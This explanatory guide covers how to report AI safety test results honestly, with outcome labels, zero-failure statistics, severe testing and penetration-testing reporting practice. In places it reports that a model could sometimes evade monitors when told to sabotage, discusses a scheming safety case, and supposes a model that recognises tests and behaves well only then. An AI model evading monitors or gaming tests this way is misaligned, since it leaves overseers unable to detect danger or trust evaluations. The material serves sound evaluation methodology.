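# How to report the results of AI safety tests without overstating them

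## What a safety test report says, and five results it must keep apart

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or answering questions about growing a virus, and grades the results. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Others measure tendency, such as whether the model lies or exceeds its permissions when nobody has asked it to. In a looser form of testing called red-teaming, people or automated attackers search for any input that makes the model misbehave. Someone then has to summarize the transcripts in a few sentences that other people can act on, and can easily claim more than the transcripts support.

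The companies that build the models do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and also brought in outside evaluators, including METR, a group of AI safety researchers. Governments also test models. Britain does so through its AI Security Institute, and the United States through the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* at NIST, the national standards agency. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute and published on the site of ISED, the federal innovation department, also counts independent researchers as evaluators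 and asks every evaluator to disclose its ties to the developer.

That disclosure matters more because a second party rarely reports a result for the same model and test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds, not only safety tests, in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks), only one party had reported a result.

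A developer publishes its test results and its conclusions about risk in a document called a model card or system card. Anthropic says it tests several snapshots of a model during training, using automated tests, expert red-teaming, outside assessments and "uplift trials", which compare how people perform a task with and without the model. It uses the results to judge the model's level of risk, and considers that judgement when deciding whether to launch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations. As of February 2026, they found no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, so an outsider who wants to check it has to start from the wording of the card.

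### Elicitation, thresholds and ruling out

A test shows what a model did with a particular tester, and an unskilled tester gets less out of it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much it matters. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

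Elicitation also includes removing obstacles such as refusals. A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot that lacked the usual safety training. A score therefore means little without a description of how the testers elicited it.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set by a developer, that calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a known type of weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new one. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Crossing a threshold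 does not always stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced both that the model had reached Critical and that the company was releasing it with strengthened protections.

Ruling out a capability means showing, with stated confidence, that it lies below a threshold. Much of the confusion comes from the negative form of the phrase. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This means the evidence did not settle whether the models could give such help, so reporting either that they can or that they cannot would overstate the result.

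Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can ever fully rule out a capability, because testers have no principled way to know whether their elicitation was as good as it could be. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at eliciting the capability. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. In 2024, however, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that current evaluations fell short of even this standard. A claim that a capability is "ruled out" is therefore honest only if it specifies the attacker. A test may support the claim for an amateur with a weekend to spare but not for a state intelligence service.

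### Five ways a test can end

The field has no agreed set of labels for test outcomes. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, defines more than two dozen terms, but none is a label for a test outcome, and the guidance does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The table below therefore gives working definitions.

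The sample wording in this section describes an invented test. A developer plans to give a chatbot 500 prompts, each asking for help breaking into a computer. The safeguard is a filter that blocks harmful answers. The testers send each prompt once with the filter off. If the answer is harmful, they send the prompt again with the filter on.

| Result | Meaning | Correct wording |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | Testers ran the test as planned and the harmful outcome did not occur in it. | "With the filter off, 300 prompts, sent once each, drew no harmful answer." |
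| Mitigated | The harmful outcome occurred without a safeguard; the safeguard stopped it or made it rarer, under stated test conditions. | "Another 20 prompts drew a harmful answer with the filter off, but not when we repeated them once with it on." |
| Bypassed | Testers produced the harmful outcome although the safeguard was active. | "Five prompts drew a harmful answer with the filter on." |
| Untested | Nobody ran a test for this hazard, condition or model version. | "We did not run the 100 prompts in languages other than English." |
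| Unmeasurable | Testers ran or attempted a test, but its result cannot answer the question behind it. | "Our graders could not score the answers to 75 prompts, so we count these as neither safe nor harmful." |

The report should count the 300 prompts and the 20 separately, even though a user who meets the chatbot with its filter on gets no harmful answer from either group. In the 300 cases the model itself gave nothing harmful, while in the 20 only the filter stopped a harmful answer from reaching the user. The difference matters when someone uses the model without the filter, and developers do sell models that way. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), but Fable is public and has additional safeguards, while vetted users can get Mythos with looser ones. A result that counts as mitigated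 for Fable can therefore be an open failure for Mythos.

"Untested" and "no failure found" are easy to confuse because neither is bad news. A developer sometimes has a good reason to skip a test. Anthropic, for example, says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. A trial skipped for this reason still counts as "untested", because its result was only predicted. Running a test may also prove little. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team found none, since bugs often escape teams with limited access or resources.

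Anthropic's card also has a clear case of an unmeasurable result. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive". The test appeared saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for the test to set an upper limit on its ability, and the people it tried to influence were simulated. The label is fair as long as nobody later reads it as "below the threshold", because a high score on a poor test is still weak evidence of danger and doesn't show that the model is safe.

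### One set of data, several percentages

Of the 500 prompts in the invented test, 300 are classed as no failure, 20 as mitigated, 5 as bypassed, 75 as unmeasurable and 100 as untested. Suppose the developer wants a single figure for the front page.

The report could give any of three figures, all arithmetically correct, depending on how it treats the 175 prompts with no usable result (100 that nobody sent and 75 whose answers nobody could score). It could write "99% safe" by counting all 175 as safe, since only five of the 500 planned prompts are known to have beaten the filter, which leaves 495. It could write "98.5% safe" by leaving them out, which gives 320 out of the 325 scored prompts. Or it could write "64% shown safe" by keeping them in the total without counting them as safe, which gives 320 out of 500.

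With the filter on, between 5 and 180 of the 500 prompts would have produced a harmful answer, or 1% to 36%. The lower figure counts only the five that did, and the higher one adds all 175 prompts whose results are unknown. Both figures assume that the 300 harmless answers would have stayed harmless with the filter on. The data alone cannot narrow that range. If those 175 prompts fail at the same rate as the scored ones, about 1.5%, the overall share is also about 1.5%. If they fail 10% of the time, it is 4.5%.

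The 98.5% figure thus assumes that the missing cases resemble the others. That may not hold, because the prompts that were never run were in other languages, where a filter built for English may do worse. Running those 100 prompts would help, though adding more English ones would not. Even if none of the 100 produced a failure, the top of the range would fall only to 16%, because 75 answers would still have no score. This analysis does not address chance, or how well any 500 prompts represent the millions that real users will send.

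The same data can also make the chatbot look worse than it is. "Up to 36% of attacks succeed" is the rate if every unknown is given its worst case, but it reads like an observed result. "One attack in five beats the filter" is true of the 25 prompts that drew a harmful answer from the bare model, because the filter stopped 20 of them, but most readers will think it means a fifth of all attempts.

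Plain counts avoid both errors and take little space. For example, a developer could write that testers scored 325 of 500 planned prompts, of which five drew a harmful answer with the filter on and 20 more did so only with it off; 75 others could not be scored, and 100 were never run. The developer can report this only if it kept the test plan. Without the plan, the total would be 400, and the report would omit the 100 untested prompts even if nobody lied. NAAIMES counts preregistration as best practice for this kind of work, meaning that evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

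### Observation, inference and decision

A safety report has three layers, and overstatement tends to happen in moving from one to the next. The observation is what happened in the test and under what conditions. The inference is what that implies about the model outside the test. The decision is what somebody then does. For the chatbot, the observation is that five of 325 scored prompts got a harmful answer past the filter. "The filter stops most requests of this kind" is an inference. It assumes that the prompts resemble real ones, that real attackers try no harder, and that the graders seldom err, and the counts are not evidence for any of these. "We will release the chatbot with the filter on" is a decision, which also requires judging how much harm is tolerable and what the product is worth.

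In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that the model is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it acts more as its developers intend. Part of the evidence is a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The conclusion may well be right, but the halved flag count is not enough to establish it, because a count can fall either when a model misbehaves less or when the monitoring catches less of what it does. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and its other alignment tests also favour Astra.

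A report can also overstate a result by presenting a precautionary decision as a finding. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. From these and other results, the company inferred that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. It added that full confidence is difficult here, and applied the protections it had given to earlier models that it had "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities". The executive summary, however, says that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". This overstatement is small, since the summary also mentions "some uncertainty", and it overstates the danger rather than the safety. But anyone who quotes only the summary's verdict will present it as a finding, when the company adopted it partly as a precaution.

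Readers make the same mistake on their own when they take a release as proof that a model passed its tests, or added safeguards as proof that it failed them. A company may add the same safeguards whether it has found a capability or merely failed to rule it out. Anthropic says that once it judges that a model has crossed a threshold and has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether the model really crossed it. That is sensible when deciding on a launch, but it leaves less evidence about what the model can do.

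AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French evaluation institute INESIA suggests settling before testing which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The chatbot's developer would then have to say in advance whether five bypasses in 325 are too many, and whether it would release the product in languages it had not tested.

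## What follows when a test finds no failure

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 300 prompts asking for help with a break-in, and graders score every answer and find none harmful. The failure rate may still be above zero, because 300 prompts can easily miss a rare failure. But a common failure would probably have shown up, and a short calculation gives the failure rate above which the test would probably have found at least one.

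If each prompt has a chance p of drawing a harmful answer, it has a chance 1 − p of drawing a harmless one. The chance that n independent prompts all draw harmless answers is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, p is about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so np is about 3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983.

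| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Harmful answers per million at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9,900 |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 30 |

A test of 300 prompts with no failures is compatible with anywhere from zero to nearly ten thousand harmful answers in a million similar requests. Quoting only one end of that range would mislead. The range does not apply to a million ordinary conversations, because most people never ask a chatbot for help with a break-in.

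Surgeons had the same problem with new keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering et al. (1995) applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations across the series. The researchers added that a higher limit in a small series reflects the smaller amount of evidence and does not show that the operation is more dangerous there.

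The 95% means that a model whose true failure rate was at or above the limit would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. The limit is also a poor best guess of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when used in a later decision, and recommends combining the data with prior knowledge of the rate. That requires a starting belief, and even the standard "neutral" ones give different results. After 300 clean trials, two of them give expected rates of about 0.33% and 0.17%.

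The count must also include every prompt that the graders scored. In the invented test with 500 planned prompts, the graders scored 325 with the filter off, and 25 of those drew a harmful answer, an observed rate of 7.7%. The other 300 can't be reported as a test with no failures, because any test would have none if its failures were removed first.

### One attempt and many attempts

A model that gives a harmful answer on 0.5% of attempts has about a 22% chance of passing a 300-prompt test without a single failure. If someone tries 200 times, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). Both percentages describe the same model, so a report that gives only one should at least state whether it is the rate per attempt or the chance over 200 attempts.

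Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small open models. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' training. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

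The 74% figure for Llama is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer at least once. Most of the answers to those requests may have been harmless, so it would be wrong to say that Llama "fails 74% of the time". The figure also depends heavily on the automated judge. If each request is tried 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would count about 63% of requests as successful even if every answer were harmless.

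Failure rates also differ from one prompt to the next, so you can't simply compound an average rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If people send n prompts once each, with chances of failure p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few bad prompts can account for most of that risk. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated each prompt's chance of failure, which can be above zero even if the one answer a tester sees is harmless, and extrapolated from the ten highest. Their forecasts are rough, but more informative than a score of zero failures. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance of failure among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value.

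### What breaks the calculation

The 1% limit for 300 clean prompts assumes, first, that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts from templates and paraphrases, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to a little over 3%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the published interval with a fuller statistical model of the dependence.

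Sampling several responses per prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not report how many of those were bad. Readers can therefore estimate the failure rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09%) but cannot work out the rate for the individual responses that users receive.

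A second assumption is that the prompts resemble real use. If they do not, a test that finds no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use, however many prompts it contains, because all the failures could lie among requests the testers never sent. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent changes of wording could shift a request's chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weaker evidence against the prompts than it may seem, because they imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

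One remedy is to replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an old model and has the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had caused trouble before. Over all 20 kinds, however, the replays did no better on average than guessing that nothing would change, and they put one form of cheating at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The study limited its prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear to rates above about 0.003%, and stating such a limit is a practice worth copying.

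The calculation also doesn't apply to an adversary, who searches for a bad prompt instead of drawing one at random. If one wording in 100,000 always works, a random test of 300 will miss it 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Testers can search the way attackers do, but as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains, adversarial search shows where a model fails without showing how probable such failures are in normal use. A red team's 40% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary users will get through.

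A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers' methods for eliciting it are weak. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, which means trying the same methods on a reference model known to have the ability. If the methods rarely bring out the ability in that model, failing to find it in a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the methods worked on them.

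Finally, graders miss some harmful answers. If a grader catches only 60% of them, the 300 clean results limit the rate of harmful answers that the grader would catch to 1%, so the limit on the true rate is 1% divided by 0.6, or about 1.7%. Graders can also flag harmless answers, which can make a safe model look dangerous. Testers can correct for both kinds of error by measuring how often the grader makes them on answers that people have already checked.

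### When no affordable test is large enough

Kaur turns this into a theorem about clean (null) results. The theorem compares the possibility that the model produces harm at a worrying rate p with the possibility that it does so at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at p/2. A clean run of n tests is more likely at the lower rate, so it reduces the odds in favour of the worrying rate. When the acceptable rate is p/2, it multiplies those odds by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

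Suppose a test has 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, and finds no failure. If the worrying failure rate is 1%, this result cuts the odds of that rate, relative to the lower rate it is compared with, roughly fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the same result only multiplies the odds by 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the worrying rate and the lower rate equally likely would then lower their probability of the worrying rate only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

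The theorem assumes a fixed scoring rule, a cap on the number of trials, and a minimum shift in the odds that counts as informative. It also assumes that the trials are roughly independent and fail at the same rate. Under these conditions, there is a boundary failure rate below which no clean run within the cap can produce the required shift, however varied the prompts are. With a cap of 100,000 trials and a required shift of a factor of two, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100,000, the test would need 138,629 trials, which is more than the cap allows. Above the boundary, a large enough test is possible within the cap, and a rate of 1% requires 138 trials.

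The exact boundary depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Taking zero as the acceptable rate, for instance, would halve the required number of trials. A stricter standard of evidence would increase it. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than a needless delay would need about 92,000 clean trials for a worrying rate of 1 in 10,000. The theorem does not identify any real hazard that falls below the boundary, and Kaur does not claim one. A large clean test is still useful, since 100,000 clean trials support an upper limit of 3 in 100,000, and the developer should report that limit.

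Kaur also calculates that, if 1% is the worrying failure rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is evidence 1.4 times as strong as a single observed failure. This is correct but easy to misunderstand. A 1% rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate. One failure that others can reproduce is enough to show that the model can produce the harmful answer, but no number of clean runs can show that it can't.

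Some newer methods fall outside the theorem because they do more than count failures in independent draws. Very rare events require such methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. From 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would usually have found no harmful answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and spend more of their samples on half-written answers that seem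 likely to become harmful. Both methods help with rare answers to a known prompt, but they don't find prompts that nobody thought to test.

### Severe tests

Refusing a thousand crude requests may be weaker evidence of a model's safety than withstanding one determined attack. Philosophers of science call this idea severe testing, and it goes back to Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. Navaie (2026) builds on it in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do, but safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. Refusing crude requests is little evidence of that, since a model with a serious hidden fault would refuse them too. In Navaie's view, a safety claim is a conjecture that gains support by surviving real attempts to refute it.

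Navaie argues that safety claims need stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse and harder to reverse. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses this number only as an analogy, because AI systems keep changing and have no comparable records of past failures. In practice, the argument leads to demands such as a hostile replication by a separate team for any major safety claim, and a published account of everything the red team tried, including what did not work.

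Kaur's arithmetic shows why severity can matter more than volume. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop ninefold, about as much as after 4,400 prompts with no failures when the worrying failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to measure. The campaign counts as one trial even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the last.

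Critics can object that no test is ever severe enough. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and aims instead for claims that outsiders can check and dispute. But if critics never say what would count as a severe test, no result can refute their claim that the model is dangerous. Both sides therefore need to agree on the attacks before anyone runs them.

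Navaie goes too far in suggesting that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. A pass raises the probability that a model is deceptive only if deceptive models pass more often than the alternatives. That may be true if the alternative is a clumsy model with obvious faults, but it generally is not if the alternative is a safe model, which also passes. Navaie also reads slightly too much into a zero count in the paper's own survey. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim, and Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common. But the upper confidence limit was 27.8%, so one paper in four could still cite one.

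### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Trials that compare two groups can also find no difference between them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

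Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. This is not the same as a 76% chance that AI made no difference.

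The interval is much more informative because it shows that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial was too small to tell these possibilities apart. At the rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

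A fair report of this result would read, "Four of 77 novices with AI and five of 76 without it completed the tasks (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial did not show that AI helped, but it did not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate." The paper's abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which is a little stronger than this interval supports. Claiming "no important difference" would require a trial that set in advance how large a difference would matter, as non-inferiority trials do with a margin.

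Reporting that "AI makes novices 42% more successful" would also overstate the results. That figure comes from a later analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes 1, which would mean no benefit, and Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. People with AI also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3%) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Together, these results make a modest benefit plausible, as the researchers say. But the trial tested beginners using the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

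### Can tests of behaviour ever show absence?

In a published safety case, a structured argument with evidence, Google DeepMind concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of the evidence is that the model did poorly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, meaning its grasp of what it is and where it is running. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objects that tests of behaviour alone cannot establish that a model lacks these abilities.

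The reviewers point out that a tester can see that the model did not edit a certain file, but not why. The model may not have understood its situation, it may have understood but done nothing, or it may have been bad at the task. The number of tests also overstates the evidence. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They add that engineers of conventional safety-critical systems cannot demonstrate failure rates near one in a billion by testing from the outside alone, and the reviewers see no reason why this should be easier for AI. They judge that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini does not reliably show these behaviours in these tests, and weakly support the broad claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

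Nobody has to rely on one kind of test. Engineers in other industries make claims about the absence of dangerous faults, and the reviewers list the evidence those engineers combine: formal analysis, testing, experience in operation, the reasons behind the design, checks on how people built the system, and independent assessment. Weak pieces of evidence can add up quickly if they are independent. If three independent campaigns like the one above each find no failure, and each result cuts the odds of danger ninefold, together they cut the odds by a factor of 729.

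The reply is weak because it assumes that the campaigns are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise all three campaigns as tests and behave well throughout. The combined factor then drops from 729 to about 14, and more campaigns of the same kind would not restore it. Kaur points out that, in general, a model that adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test limits what all the tests together can reveal. Evidence that does not depend on how the model chooses to behave, such as an examination of its internal workings or proof that it had no access to the systems it would need, could avoid that limit. Kaur leaves open how much weight to give such evidence alongside test scores.

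## How security testing labels its results

In a penetration test, an organisation authorises people to attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Security testers had to work out how to report a failed attack long before AI developers did. Their field also has several official lists of result labels with written definitions, which AI testing lacks.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a US government guide also known as NIST SP 800-115, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) covers businesses that handle payment cards. Some organisations use both guides, and the University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* requires both.

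### Scope, limits and dates

Before the attack, the testers and the owner agree on a written plan. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that it list the systems the testers may attack and the addresses of those they may not. An owner might exclude the payroll database, for example, because an outage would do too much damage. The plan also sets the testing hours and lists the forbidden methods.

The two sides should also agree on when the test ends. In an example from the PCI Security Standards Council, a clothing retailer needs no further testing once the tester has extracted data from a database or gained command-line access to a web server. A test that ends this way proves that there was a way in but doesn't rule out others.

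During discovery, the testers map the target and compare its software with databases of known flaws. They then try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. "A scanner found a possible flaw" is a weaker finding than "a tester used the flaw to read customer records", and a report should make clear which happened. The council wants reports to include weaknesses that the testers had good reason not to exploit.

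The council's outline for the final report has separate headings for scope, methods and limitations, such as restricted testing hours or special handling of old machines. Testers also record problems they met during the test, such as a defence system that blocked their traffic. People who receive the report can use a checklist to confirm that it gives the dates of the test as well as its own date, since the findings describe the system only as it was during the test. The council expects a new test at least once a year and after any significant change.

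These details matter most when a test finds little. Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers often work within fixed hours, while real attackers can take as long as they like. A firewall between the tester and the target can block a probe, so the tester misses a flaw in the target. Administrators also sometimes tighten their settings for the test and loosen them afterwards, so a clean result no longer describes the system in use.

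The PCI Security Standards Council recommends configuring active defences so that they do not block the tester. The test then shows whether the service itself would withstand an attack if those defences failed. The testers in the invented chatbot example sent each prompt with the filter off for the same reason.

### What a retest can establish

After the owner repairs the weaknesses, the tester checks the repairs. The council's outline for a retest report lists the dates of the original test and the retest, the original findings and the new results. According to the security firm Blaze Information Security, the current card standard still requires this retesting.

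The council prescribes no labels for the new results. Scarfone and colleagues track repairs as accomplished, partially accomplished or pending, but these words describe the repair work and not what a retest found. Suppose a tester discovers that an attacker can plant malicious code through a shop's search box. After the repair, a retest report could use four labels:

| Label | What the tester found |
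|---|---|
| Fixed | The attack no longer works in the search box, and the tester could not make it work elsewhere in the shop. |
| Partly fixed | The search box now rejects the code, but the form for customer reviews accepts it. |
| Unfixed | The original attack still works. |
| Accepted | The original attack still works, and a named manager has decided to live with it. |

The label "accepted" records a decision as well as a test result. If the report gives only the decision, readers cannot tell whether anyone repeated the attack.

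Scarfone and colleagues say that testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly. But an exact repeat would miss the review form, and the council warns that a weakness in one place is often a sign of the same mistake elsewhere. A good retest therefore repeats the old attack and then tries variations. Some organisations skip the retest and have the responsible staff sign a statement that they made the repairs. Scarfone and colleagues accept that this can be cheaper in the short term but warn that it is risky. Anyone who relies on such a statement when reporting a repair should say so, because readers could otherwise take "fixed" to mean that someone had tried the attack again.

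### Clean reports and short letters

In the council's example, the retailer corrected every weakness of high or medium severity within 90 days. It did not have to correct two low-severity weaknesses to get a "clean report": its backup site had no intrusion prevention system, and an attacker could take the shops offline by sending requests very slowly. The council calls both serious for a retailer but not relevant to the card rules. The report was clean under those rules, but a customer who worries about outages would want to know about both weaknesses.

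Many clients, who usually also pay for the test, show their own customers only a short attestation letter in which the testing firm confirms that it did the work. Scarfone and colleagues warn that the details in the full report would give an attacker "a blueprint and roadmap". That is a good reason to keep the report private, but it doesn't justify leaving the scope out of the letter.

A tester could truthfully write in a letter about the retailer, "We tested the company's online shops, and no high- or medium-severity weaknesses remain." Readers would not learn that the tester only sampled the third shop, to check that it matched the second, or that the image servers were out of scope. A better letter, with invented dates, would be only slightly longer: "From 3 to 14 March, at off-peak hours, we tested two of the company's three shops in full and sampled the third. The image servers were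 out of scope. No high- or medium-severity weaknesses remain, and two low-severity ones are still open."

### XCCDF: recording the checks that did not run

NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* (Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) defines a file format for security checklists that a computer can run. A typical rule sets a minimum password length. The specification allows nine results for each rule.

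| Result | Meaning | Nearest result of an AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The system met the rule. | No failure found |
| fail | The system did not meet the rule. | A failure, or "bypassed" if a safeguard was active |
| error | The tool could not finish the check, for example because it lacked permission. | Unmeasurable |
| unknown | The tool had a problem, for example with interpreting the output of the check. | Unmeasurable |
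| notchecked | The tool did not evaluate the rule. | Untested |
| notselected | The chosen checklist did not include the rule. | Untested |
| notapplicable | The rule concerns another version or a feature that is not installed. | None |
| informational | The check only collected facts for an auditor. | None |
| fixed | The system failed, and then a person or tool repaired it. | None |

The file must contain a result for every selected rule, so a check that never ran still appears in the record. But results for unselected rules are optional, so a very short checklist can produce all passes. NIST warns that results have meaning only in relation to the rules behind them, and recommends ways to keep the two together, such as a lasting link to the exact version of the checklist.

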